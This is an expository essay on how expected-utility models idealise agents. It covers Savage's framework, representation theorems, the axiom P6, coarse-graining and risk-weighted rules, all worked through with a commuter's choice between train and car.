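# Idealisation in expected-utility models: exact probabilities, fine detail and bounded agents

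## The parts of an expected-utility model and the detail it assumes

Expected-utility theory is an account of rational choice under uncertainty. Under its central rule, an agent rates each available act by the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and chooses an act with the highest rating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as the orthodox normative theory, meaning the standard view of how people should choose, not of how they do. Researchers outside philosophy have also long used the theory. Thoma's *Decision Theory* mentions studies of insurance, voter turnout, judicial decisions and class differences in education, all of which rely on it.

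To apply the rule, a theorist needs a list of every relevant possibility, with an exact probability and value for each. No real person has such a list or such numbers. Theorists know this but assume that an agent has them in order to build a model or set a standard, which makes the assumption an idealisation.

### A commuter's choice

Suppose a commuter can travel to work by train or by car. The probability of arriving on time is 0.9 by train and 0.7 by car. Being on time is worth 10 to the commuter and being late is worth 0. The train scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and the car scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the commuter should take the train.

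Taking the train and taking the car are the acts. Being on time and being late are the outcomes, which are what the acts lead to. The theory assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. The calculation so far has no states. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and that helps determine what an act leads to. "The commuter arrives on time" is not a state, because it depends on which act the commuter picks. There are four states here, one for each combination of whether the trains run and whether the road is clear.

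| | Trains run, road clear (0.63) | Trains run, road jammed (0.27) | Trains fail, road clear (0.07) | Trains fail, road jammed (0.03) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Car | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The probabilities at the head of the columns are calculated as if train failures and traffic jams were independent. Snow that stops both trains and cars would change the four probabilities, but the scores stay at 9 and 7 as long as the two "trains run" columns add up to 0.9 and the two "road clear" columns to 0.7.

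This way of laying out a decision comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In the scheme of Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, an act simply is a function that attaches one outcome (his word is "consequence") to each state. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(O₁) + p(S₂) × u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ) × u(Oₘ),

where S₁ to Sₘ are the states, p gives their probabilities, and u gives the utility of the outcome that A has in each state. For the formula to work, the states must exclude one another and together cover every case. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, adds two conditions that Savage needs. The agent's act must not influence which state obtains, or the same probabilities could not serve for both rows of the table. And the utility of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it comes about.

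The numbers 10 and 0 are a choice of scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the commuter's scale had put "on time" at 5 and "late" at 1, the train would score 4.6 and the car 3.8, with the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant and adding any constant does not change what they represent. With only two outcomes, the utilities therefore show only that being on time is better than being late, and the rule reduces to picking whichever act is more likely to get the commuter there on time. Exact utilities start to matter when a third outcome falls between the other two.

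### What the labels leave out

An expected-utility model assigns utilities to a great many outcomes. A commuter who is "on time" may have had a seat or stood for forty minutes, and may have arrived dry or soaked. Bradley points out that the cost of a ticket is trivial in an ordinary month but serious in a month with a medical emergency or an unexpected credit card bill, so "pays for a ticket" has no settled utility until the description includes the other bills.

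Thoma reports a test from the decision theorist James Joyce for whether an outcome is described fully enough. A description fails if there is some circumstance that would make the agent strictly prefer the outcome with it to the same outcome without it. "On time" fails if the commuter cares about getting a seat. Thoma's own example is a choice between a year on a boat and a year at home, with two states, boat seaworthy and boat not seaworthy. She calls her table "hopelessly underspecified" because it leaves out, among other things, how much money she would have.

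Such omissions can change which option scores higher. Suppose the label "late" covered both a ten-minute delay from a traffic jam and an hour's delay from a train failure. If arriving on time is worth 10, arriving ten minutes late 8 and arriving an hour late 0, the car now scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, which beats the train's 9.

The choice also affects the rest of the commuter's life, since small differences in when and how people move about have large effects later. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that Hitler would almost certainly not have existed if his father, hours or even months before the conception, had run to the shop for soap instead of walking. Choosing between train and car has such effects too, though nobody can trace them.

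When a table leaves out relevant detail, Savage's standard remedy is to split its states. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelette, there are four states instead of two. Savage thought this remedy was quite general, and he may be right, but each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of possibilities. Twenty such questions about the commuter's morning (is there a seat, is it raining, is the lift at the station working) give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The textbook just mentioned considers a robot with opinions about 50 logically independent propositions, which it describes as an absurdly small number. The robot's designer would have to allow for 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than 1.1 quadrillion, each with its own probability and utility unless some further assumption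 connects them.

All of this describes a single morning. A state at a time is a description of the world at one moment, and a complete history is a full description of the world at every time, past and future. The number of possible histories grows much faster than the number of moments. By the textbook's calculation, if there are 100 possible states at each moment, there are 100¹⁰ histories just ten moments long, which is a one followed by twenty zeros.

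A state in the commuter's table can cover more than one moment. Savage's theory makes no formal reference to time, and a state in his sense may include facts about any number of dates. His examples of what a person might be uncertain about range from whether one egg is rotten, through the noon temperature in Chicago on every day for four thousand years, to the entire history of the universe. A complete history, however, includes what the commuter does, which no state may include, so it is better thought of as an outcome described as finely as possible. Thoma notes that Richard Jeffrey, whose theory is the best-known alternative to Savage's, defined outcomes so that each entails both an act and a state.

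Coarse-graining, which means treating many detailed possibilities as one, can reduce a million possibilities to a usable table. In Savage's egg example, a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, can be in 2¹² = 4,096 conditions. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg among them needs just two states, and "the brown egg is rotten" combines 2,048 of the finer ones. The smaller description covers the same cases as the larger one but ignores some of the differences between them. Savage distinguished this from leaving cases out, as when a person drops states that seem virtually impossible.

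Coarse-graining loses nothing when the agent is indifferent among all the possibilities in a group. A commuter who does not mind standing, for example, can ignore seats. When the agent is not indifferent, the group's utility must be some kind of average, which depends on how probable each member is. If "late" covers both ten minutes and an hour, its utility is different for a driver than for a train passenger, because the probabilities of the two delays differ.

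### Four assumptions

People who call expected-utility theory unrealistic often mean different things. Their complaints concern at least four assumptions, and an agent can meet any three of them and fail the fourth.

Full awareness is the assumption that the agent has conceived of every relevant possibility. If the office will be closed today and this has never crossed the commuter's mind, the commuter's table has no column for a closure. A closure the commuter merely thought very unlikely would still have a column, with a small probability above it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. Absent-mindedness is therefore enough for limited awareness, though there are deeper cases. They describe a conservationist deciding whether to release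 a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist's table has one state in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not, but none in which the moth itself becomes a pest. The example is based on an Australian episode of the 1920s in which the moth controlled the cactus, but other introductions of this kind ended badly.

Dietrich, an economist, sorts these failures by whether they affect states or outcomes, and by whether the agent's concepts are too coarse or leave some cases out. He also notes that Savage's axioms imply that there are infinitely many states, yet allow as few as two outcomes. The commuter's table therefore has enough outcomes, "on time" and "late", but its four columns give too few states.

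A commuter who has considered every possibility may still lack exact probabilities. Bradley contrasts two kinds of uncertainty about when a visitor will arrive. Someone who doesn't know the traffic or the route can still put reasonable probabilities on various arrival times, but someone who has no idea whether the visitor has set out, or even means to come, has nothing to base them on. How much this matters depends on the choice. In the original two-outcome table, the commuter needs only to judge that the train is more likely than the car to be on time. In the version with ten-minute delays, the car scores 9.4, so the train scores higher only if its probability of being on time is above 0.94. A commuter who can only place that probability between 0.9 and 0.95 can't tell from the formula which to take.

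Exact utilities are a further requirement. Bradley imagines a buyer who knows every specification of a Porsche and a Ferrari but still cannot say whether speed matters more than safety. Models usually exclude such cases by assuming completeness, which means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that not everyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Bradley goes further and says that completeness "cannot plausibly be said to be a requirement of rationality". Exact utilities require even more than completeness, because they also specify how much better one outcome is than another.

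The expected-utility rule specifies which act to choose, not how the agent should arrive at it, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses. Critics sometimes overlook this and attack the theory for requiring agents to calculate. A commuter who takes the train every day out of habit may maximise expected utility without calculating anything. The ideal agent does not need to calculate either, because the probability axioms require certainty in whatever follows logically from things the agent is certain of. This assumption is called logical omniscience. The textbook illustrates it with an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people accept, but hardly anyone would find it in time. A logically omniscient agent would know it already, along with the ten-thousandth digit of π. Savage conceded that his idealised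 person could not be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that can be proved or disproved.

Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, drew up a similar list in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, reprinted in 2010 with an introduction by McSweeney. He wrote that the classical view requires the agent to be able to specify exactly what the outcomes are, with no room for "unanticipated consequences", order them all from better to worse, and attach definite pay-offs and probabilities to them. He found no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity.

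Easing one of these demands tends to increase another. Bradley observes that if the commuter is unsure what an umbrella will achieve in the rain, a theorist can refine the states to include the wind and the condition of the umbrella, but the agent must then conceive of these details and assign them probabilities. The alternative is to keep the description coarse and say only that the commuter has an umbrella up. But how good that outcome is depends on details the description omits, such as how cold the rain is, so its utility must account for the uncertainty that the states leave out.

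### Questions in dispute

Bradley acknowledges that theorists assume complete preferences partly because this makes the mathematics easier. He thinks a better reason is that it should at least be possible to complete a person's preferences without contradiction, so studying the complete case reveals constraints on the incomplete one. Savage compared his principles to those of logic. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, but people use logic to catch inconsistencies, and he wanted to use his principles to "police my own decisions" in the same way. Theorists who try to drop these assumptions may only move them elsewhere. According to *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026), economists typically model unawareness with a universal state space, large enough to contain any model the agent might consider. The economist therefore still has the full list of possibilities,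 even though the agent does not.

It is contested whether complete histories are harder for an agent to handle than states at a time. The number of possible histories grows very fast, but nobody could fully describe even a single instant. Thoma sets out a different worry about fine descriptions. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C appears to be inconsistent. But if "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as two outcomes, the preferences no longer form a cycle. A theory that always allows outcomes to be divided in this way rules out very little.

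What expected-utility theory requires of a bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and computing power, depends partly on what the theory is for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that everyone accepts these limits but that people disagree about how far they should shape philosophical theory. Thoma distinguishes using expected utility to judge whether a choice was rational from using it to guide the person choosing, and allows that it might be good for the first and bad for the second. Joyce holds that a person may rely on a simplified decision table when justified in believing that the full one would give the same answer. Thoma thinks this may be too strict for a theory meant to guide action. If deliberation takes a lot of time or effort and the simplified table's answer is close enough, an agent might do well to act on it even when fairly sure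 that the full table would recommend something else.

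## How the axioms produce exact probabilities and utilities

Decision theorists usually derive numbers like the commuter's 0.9 and 10 from preferences. They start with an agent who only ranks options as better, worse or equally good, and they set out axioms, or conditions that the ranking must meet. They then prove that any ranking that meets the axioms matches a ranking by expected utility, for some choice of probabilities and utilities. This result is called a representation theorem.

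All the representation theorems that Thoma surveys assume completeness and transitivity. Transitivity means that an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. The theorems differ in what the agent ranks, and in whether they start from given probabilities or derive them along with the utilities.

### Utility when the chances are known

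In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published one of the earliest of these theorems in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a stated probability for each. Thoma notes that these probabilities may be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief, so long as they are exact and the theorist knows them at the start.

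In the three-outcome version of the commuter's choice, being on time has a utility of 10 and being an hour late has a utility of 0. To find the utility of being ten minutes late, the theorist offers the commuter a choice between a certain ten-minute delay and a lottery with a chance x of being on time and a chance 1 − x of being an hour late. The commuter takes the lottery when x is 1 and the delay when x is 0. If the two are equally good when x is 0.8, the delay has a utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. A utility of exactly 8 also implies that the commuter takes the delay whenever x is below 0.8, even at 0.799, and the lottery whenever x is above 0.8, even at 0.801.

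The method needs two more axioms. Continuity guarantees that some x makes the lottery and the delay equally good. Independence means that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to an otherwise identical lottery with the same chance of B. Swapping one part of a lottery for something equally good therefore leaves the whole lottery as good as it was.

This is enough to explain why the agent's ranking follows expected utility. The car gives a 0.7 chance of being on time and a 0.3 chance of a ten-minute delay. The commuter finds that delay exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.8 chance of being on time and a 0.2 chance of being an hour late, so the theorist can replace the delay with the lottery. The car then gives a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 chance of being on time, and otherwise an hour's delay. The train gives a 0.9 chance of being on time, and otherwise an hour's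 delay. Both options now have the same two possible outcomes, so the commuter prefers the car, which has the higher chance of being on time. Multiplying 0.94 and 0.9 by 10 gives the expected utilities of 9.4 and 9 calculated earlier.

Thoma points out that any change of scale keeps the ratios between differences in utility. On the scale from 0 to 10, "on time" is 10, "ten minutes late" is 8 and "an hour late" is 0, so the differences are 2 and 8, a ratio of one to four. If "on time" is 5 and "an hour late" is 1, "ten minutes late" becomes 4.2 and the differences are 0.8 and 3.2, which is the same ratio. The preferences fix that ratio exactly, but not how many times better one outcome is than another, since 10 is 1.25 times 8 while 5 is about 1.19 times 4.2.

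### Measuring a probability with a coin

Most decisions do not come with stated chances, so Savage derived both the agent's probabilities and utilities from preferences. A coin example shows how this is possible.

Suppose the commuter is sure that a coin is fair. Ten tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible results, and the commuter does not mind which of them a prize depends on. The theorist offers a choice between two bets with the same prize of £100. One pays if the trains run tomorrow, and the other pays if the ten tosses give one of k listed results. The commuter prefers the train bet when k is 0 and the coin bet when k is 1,024. A longer list always makes the coin bet better, so the preference switches only once as k increases.

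Suppose the commuter prefers the trains when k is 921 and the coin when k is 922. The probability that the trains run then lies between 921/1,024 and 922/1,024, or roughly 0.8994 and 0.9004. The theorist can find where the preference switches with ten questions by setting k to the middle of the remaining range each time. Here the values of k are 512, 768, 896, 960, 928, 912, 920, 924, 922 and 921.

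An eleventh toss doubles the number of possible results to 2,048, so the commuter can be asked about the middle of the gap, where k is 1,843. If the commuter still prefers the trains, the probability lies between 1,843/2,048 and 1,844/2,048. Each further toss halves the gap, and after twenty tosses it is less than one in a million. If the tossing continues without end, only one number lies inside every gap, and that number is the commuter's exact probability. If the commuter is ever indifferent, the measurement ends with an exact fraction.

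Completeness guarantees that the agent has an answer to every question. A real commuter might prefer the trains up to a k of 850 and the coin from 960, and have no view in between. The method would then give only a range, as it does in theories without completeness. Having no view is different from being indifferent. Savage suggested that adding a small bonus to one of two options should settle the choice of an agent who is indifferent. A commuter with no view when k is 900 might still have none if the prize for the coin bet rose to £101. Savage admitted that his test is partly circular, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

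The prize must also be worth the same whether or not the trains run. A free taxi ride would be a bad prize because the bet on the trains would pay out only when a taxi is least useful, making the measured probability too low.

The coin itself is an assumption about the agent. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, discusses Savage's remarks on it. Bruno de Finetti, an earlier theorist of subjective probability, had assumed that the agent can divide the possibilities into any number of equally probable parts. Savage thought critics might fairly call this postulate "flagrantly ad hoc". He thought belief in a fair coin would make it more acceptable, but he called such a coin "a considerable idealization".

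Frank Ramsey had proposed a different order in 1926, measuring utilities first and then using them to find probabilities. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) reconstructs his method. Ramsey needed only one proposition that the agent believes to degree one half and does not care about for its own sake. He used even bets on this proposition to find equal steps of value, which gave him the utilities, and from these he found other probabilities. Suppose an outcome worth 9 for certain is as good as a gamble that gives 10 if the trains run and 0 if they do not. The probability that they run is then (9 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.9. This method measures probability only if all such gambles on the same proposition yield the same number, and Ramsey made this an axiom. Gaifman and Liu object that the axiom is algebraically equivalent to assuming that the agent already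 weighs values by a fixed number for each proposition, which would mean that Ramsey assumed much of what he meant to derive.

### Savage's axioms

Savage's axioms concern preferences between acts. In words, they are as follows.

- P1: The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- P2: If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
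- P3: If the agent prefers one outcome to another when both are certain, the agent also prefers to have the better one on any event, unless the agent treats that event as virtually impossible.
- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: The agent prefers at least one outcome to some other.
- P6: Small enough events cannot reverse a strict preference.
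- P7: An agent who finds an act at least as good as each outcome that a second act might give also finds it at least as good as the second act.

P2 formalises what Savage called the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. The businessman should therefore buy it even if he doesn't know who will win. P3 and P4 rule out the problem with the taxi ride. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

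P6 is the axiom that makes the probabilities exact. Its full statement is this: if the agent strictly prefers act f to act g, then for any outcome a there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events P₁, …, Pₙ such that, for every Pᵢ,

- the agent prefers the act that gives a on Pᵢ and agrees with f elsewhere to g, and
- the agent prefers f to the act that gives a on Pᵢ and agrees with g elsewhere.

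The outcome a can be arbitrarily good or bad. Suppose the commuter prefers the car to the train, and let a be death in a crash. P6 requires that, with enough tosses of the coin, the commuter still prefers the car even if one particular sequence of heads and tails would mean death. It therefore excludes an agent who considers some outcome so bad that they would not accept any chance of it, however small, for a shorter journey.

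No finite table can satisfy P6. The least probable column in the commuter's original table, in which the trains fail and the road is jammed, has a probability of 0.03. Let f give £100 in that column and nothing elsewhere, and let g give nothing in any column. The commuter prefers f to g, so P6 requires a division of the states into events so small that £100 on any one of them would be worse than f. But each event must contain at least one column, so its probability is at least 0.03 and £100 on it would be no worse than f. Ten coin tosses would split the four columns into 4,096, but the same argument would then apply to the least probable of these, so P6 can hold only if events can be divided without end.

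Gaifman and Liu note that preferences over a finite set of events constrain the probabilities but generally do not determine them. The commuter's four columns can form sixteen events, including the empty event and the whole table. Probabilities of 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03 rank these events in the same order as 0.60, 0.28, 0.08 and 0.04. An order can also meet all of de Finetti's conditions on "more probable than" and still fit no probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found such an order in 1959, for the events over five states.

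Given P6, Savage did not need equally probable parts. According to Liu, Savage's proof uses almost uniform divisions, in which any r parts together are no more probable than any r + 1 parts. An event's probability is then approximately the fraction of the parts needed to match it in probability, and the error shrinks to zero as the number of parts grows. Once the agent has exact probabilities, the utilities follow much as they do for von Neumann and Morgenstern.

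### More acts than anyone could perform

Savage's agent ranks far more acts than are actually available. Savage defined preferences between outcomes as preferences between constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. An agent prefers a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one if they prefer an act that gives the six-egg omelette in every state to one that gives the five-egg omelette in every state. This definition assumes that there is a constant act for every outcome. Savage's proof also assumes that any two acts can be combined into an act that gives the outcomes of one in some states and the outcomes of the other in the rest. If there are finitely many states, these two assumptions make every function from states to outcomes an act.

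The commuter's four states and two outcomes give 2⁴ = 16 acts, but only two of them are real options. One of the other fourteen makes the commuter late when the trains run and the road is clear, but on time in every other state. Ten states and four outcomes give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 acts, and completeness then applies to about 550 billion pairs.

Many of these acts are impossible. In Savage's kitchen example, the constant act for a good six-egg omelette must produce one even when the sixth egg is rotten. In Gaifman and Liu's example, the constant act for "arrived by plane" has a traveller arriving by plane even when the flight is cancelled. Thoma's example is an act that brings great happiness even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow.

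A defender of Savage could reply that the agent need not imagine the same omelette, only something just as good. Savage suggested that outcomes might be called states of the person, as opposed to states of the world. This helps with the rotten egg, since the cook might have some other breakfast of equal value, but it does not help much with the apocalypse, where it is hard to imagine anything as good as the omelette.

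More detailed outcomes make the problem worse. Savage's outcomes need enough detail to have the same value in every state. But although "on time" can happen in a state in which the trains fail, "on time, by train, with a seat" cannot. If the outcome is a complete history, it settles which state obtained, so the constant act that yields it in every state is contradictory in all the others. The detail that fixes an outcome's utility therefore rules out the hypothetical acts that Savage would use to measure it. Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's theory needs no constant acts, but it does not fully determine the probabilities and utilities.

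### What Gaifman and Liu remove

Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's theorem can be proved with just two constant acts, which give outcomes of different value and fix the ends of the utility scale. Suppose these outcomes are £10, with a utility of 1, and nothing, with a utility of 0. Suppose also that the cook thinks the sixth egg is good with a probability of 0.8. To measure the utility of the six-egg omelette without asking the cook to imagine a good one made with a rotten egg, the theorist considers an act that gives the omelette if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. The theorist compares this act with a bet that pays £10 on part of the event that the egg is good, and varies the size of that part. If the cook values the act and the bet equally when the part has a probability of 0.6, the omelette has a utility of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

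Savage's omelette example has two states and six outcomes, so his system contains 6² = 36 acts. Combining the outcome of one of the cook's three real acts in one state with the outcome of any of the three in the other gives only nine acts, plus those that involve the two constant acts. One of the nine gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with no saucer to wash. A cook would have to know whether the egg was good before breaking it to achieve this, but each outcome is possible in the state to which the act assigns it.

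Their other result concerns which events the agent must have views about. Savage assumed that an agent with views about each event in an infinite list, such as "the first head comes on toss 1", "on toss 2" and so on, also has views about every infinite combination of them. Such a collection of events is called a σ-algebra. Savage thought it peculiar to require one, because his probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events, but he saw no other way to complete the proof. He split an event into two roughly equal parts with a small remainder, repeatedly shrank the remainder, and joined infinitely many pieces to obtain two halves. Gaifman and Liu avoid this infinite step by building a tree of repeated splits and shrinking all its remainders together until they are too small to matter.

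The agent's probabilities are still exact and unique, but events with every possible probability are no longer guaranteed to exist. In Savage's system, any event contains a part with exactly a third of its probability, while in theirs the part's share is only guaranteed to be as close to a third as one likes. They can construct a model that satisfies P1 to P6 in which no event has a probability of exactly one half, so a fair coin is impossible. This settles a puzzle for Savage, who had found P6 more natural than de Finetti's assumption of equal parts and was surprised that P6 seemed to imply that assumption.

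Their version also covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes. Savage had considered such a limit, noting that the possible lengths of a human life are finite in number if one rounds to the nearest microsecond and ignores lives of more than a thousand years. He rejected the argument because it would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his aim was to explain what personal probability is, which requires only a choice among finitely many options with finitely many outcomes. Their reply seems right for the choices people actually face.

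Much of the idealisation remains. The agent must still be logically omniscient, satisfy completeness and P6, and have preferences over infinitely many events, although these events can now be listed one after another. Gaifman and Liu use "more realistic" to mean that the agent need not treat impossible fantasies as serious options, not that the agent reasons with limited resources.

Liu defends this way of choosing what to drop. He holds that an idealisation is acceptable only if the theorist can conceive of what it asks of the agent. Drawing every consequence of a belief passes this test because, although nobody can do it, people know what it is to draw one consequence and can imagine continuing. A coin tossed a million times passes for the same reason, and the omelette made with a rotten egg seems to fail. Liu allows that what counts as excessive idealisation sometimes depends on the purpose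 of the model and the taste of the theorist. Even so, his test separates two easily confused complaints, that an agent has too much of an ordinary ability and that nobody can say what the ability would be.

### A summary of preferences or a quantity in the mind

Thoma distinguishes two interpretations of probabilities and utilities. Constructivists, among whom she counts Savage, hold that the numbers are only a convenient way to describe a pattern of preferences. Realists hold that the numbers measure something in the agent's mind, usually degrees of belief and strengths of desire.

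For a constructivist, "the probability is 0.9" is shorthand for an endless series of preferences between bets on the trains and bets on the coin. Calling the number unrealistic then means only that the agent does not have those preferences. The agent may not rank some pairs of bets, or may have conflicting rankings. If the preferences break the axioms, the agent has no probability, not even a vague one that the number misrepresents. The advice to maximise expected utility also changes meaning, as Thoma explains. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms already maximises expected utility by acting on them, so the advice matters only to other agents, who would have to revise their preferences until they satisfy the axioms.

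Gaifman and Liu point out that people decide in the opposite direction, from beliefs and desires to preferences. The cook reaches a preference by thinking about how likely the egg is to be rotten and how annoying it would be to wash the saucer, not by consulting a ranking of acts. This favours realism about beliefs and desires, although it does not show that they come in exact amounts. Savage wanted decisions, not introspection, to determine what an agent prefers, at least in principle.

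For a realist, an exact number is unrealistic if nothing in the agent's mind is that precise. The commuter may feel fairly confident that the trains will run even if no fact makes that confidence 0.9 rather than 0.901. A representation theorem cannot settle whether there is such a fact because, as Thoma notes, it shows that expected utility can represent the agent, which leaves room for other representations. For instance, the same choices would be predicted if the commuter had a degree of belief of 0.81 (the square of 0.9) that the trains will run, and took the square root of every degree of belief before calculating averages.

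Realists therefore need a separate reason to think that expected utility describes what motivates the agent, or what should. Thoma reports an argument from Richard Pettigrew. If utility covers everything an agent cares about, the agent should be guided by the best available estimate of utility. De Finetti proved that any estimate that isn't a probability-weighted average is further from the truth, whatever happens, than some estimate that is. But the argument assumes that the agent already has exact probabilities and utilities, so it cannot show that anyone has them.

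The two readings differ on some agents. Suppose a commuter has no real opinion on most of the coin questions and answers them on a whim, but then sticks to the answers so carefully that they satisfy every axiom. A constructivist would say that this commuter has an exact probability, while a realist would say that its last several decimal places measure nothing. Suppose another commuter's confidence in the trains is exactly 0.9, but the commuter gets muddled and makes circular choices. A realist can say that this commuter has an exact probability and has failed to act on it, while a constructivist can't assign one until the choices are no longer circular.

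## The case for complete worlds grouped into coarser outcomes

A defender of the orthodox theory can say that labels such as "on time" and "late" are only abbreviations, and that utilities belong first to complete histories, which philosophers also call possible worlds. A complete world has no missing details that could make it better or worse for the agent. On this view, a coarser outcome such as "on time by train" is a group of worlds, and its utility is an average of theirs. This would explain how each label can have one exact utility, which may seem odd when each covers many different mornings.

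Savage called the fully detailed decision problem the grand world and a simplified version of it a small world. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give two reasons for thinking that an agent should ultimately solve the grand-world problem. First, value lies in the detailed outcomes, and decision theory is supposed to tell people how best to achieve what they value. Second, a description of the problem should include any detail that might change the agent's decision.

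### The averaging formula

Let p(w given A) be the probability of world w if the agent chooses act A. The expected utility of A is then

EU(A) = Σ p(w given A) × u(w),

where Σ means adding up the results for every world. Now take a group E of worlds, in all of which the agent does A. The probability of any one world in the group is the probability of the group multiplied by that world's share of it:

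p(w given A) = p(E given A) × p(w given E).

The worlds in E therefore contribute p(E given A) × Σ p(w given E) × u(w) to the total, where the sum covers only the worlds in E. Let the utility of the group be

u(E) = Σ p(w given E) × u(w).

The group then contributes p(E given A) × u(E), which is the entry a coarse table would have for it. This holds for every group, so the coarse table and the full list of worlds give the same expected utility.

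Suppose that half of the commuter's punctual train journeys are in a window seat, worth 11, and half are in an aisle seat, worth 9. The utility of "on time by train" is then 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 9 = 10. The coarse table gives the train 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and the finer one also gives it 0.45 × 11 + 0.45 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Smith proves the general result in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* and describes it as a variant of a well-known theorem.

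This answers well the complaint that twenty yes-or-no questions about one morning produce over a million possibilities. A commuter with the right averages needs only two utilities for the train, however many combinations of seat, weather and lift lie behind them. But the formula only specifies what the coarse utility must be. If the commuter assigns a utility of 10 based on a general feeling about punctual mornings, the table is reliable only to the extent that this feeling matches the average.

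### When one label needs two utilities

The derivation assumed that the agent does the same act in every world in the group. Without that condition, the same coarse outcome may have different utilities under different acts. Suppose the commuter can take the 7.40 or the 8.05, and each has a 0.9 probability of arriving on time. The 7.40 is emptier, so a commuter who arrives on time has a 0.8 chance of a window seat on it, but only a 0.2 chance on the 8.05. The utility of "on time by train" is then 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 9 = 10.6 for the earlier train and 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.4 for the later one. The expected utilities of taking the two trains are 9.54 and 8.46, but they would be equal if the table used 10 as the utility of "on time by train" for both.

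The label "on time" can serve both trains only if the average happens to be the same for each. Otherwise the theorist must split it into "on time by the 7.40" and "on time by the 8.05". Smith avoids the problem by including in each outcome's description the act that led to it.

That solution adds to Savage's difficulty with constant acts, since only taking the 7.40 can lead to "on time by the 7.40". Richard Jeffrey's theory, which applies the averaging formula to propositions of any kind, avoids the difficulty.

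### Rules that depend on the grouping

Other decision rules can give different answers at different levels of detail. People often ignore very small risks, and Smith examines a rule that formalises this by dropping every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. He imagines drilling into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, and half of these have blue asbestos and half brown. If the threshold is one in 15,000, "releases asbestos dust" is above it, and the danger may be bad enough to rule out drilling. But if the table lists "releases blue dust" and "releases brown dust" separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000, so the rule drops both and permits drilling. Adding more detail doesn't solve the problem, because if the table distinguishes the exact quantity and composition of everything the drill might release, every outcome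 falls below the threshold and there is nothing left to average.

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends a more prominent rule, risk-weighted expected utility. It allows an agent to give extra weight to how things go in the worse cases. List the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and let q₂ be the probability of getting at least u₂, q₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The rule is

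REU = u₁ + r(q₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the rule gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less and the agent avoids risk.

With r(p) = p², the train scores 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 on the coarse description and 0.9² × 9 + 0.45² × 2 = 7.695 on the finer one. Suppose a neighbour offers a lift certain to be worth 7.9. The commuter should refuse it if the table leaves out seats and accept it if the table includes them.

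Changing the utility in the coarse table fixes the train example, but the same repair does not always work. Under this rule, an even chance of 9 or 11 is worth 9 + 0.5² × 2 = 9.5, and 0.81 × 9.5 is also 7.695. In an example from Thoma and Weisberg, a gamble gives 0, 1 or 2, each with a probability of one third, and scores 5/9. If the theorist groups the outcomes 0 and 1, an even chance between them is worth 1/4 by itself. With that value for the group, the gamble scores only 4/9. The group would need a utility of 3/8 to bring the score back to 5/9, so its proper value depends on what else is in the gamble.

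In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak answers Rachael Briggs's objection that agents who follow Buchak's rule lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak agrees that groups of outcomes have no fixed utility under her rule, and that it applies only to fully specified outcomes. She considers it a merit that the agent must know more before deciding, because the extra facts are relevant. She accepts that there is a practical drawback but maintains that these agents can still simplify their decisions in natural ways.

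### Certain prizes in an uncertain life

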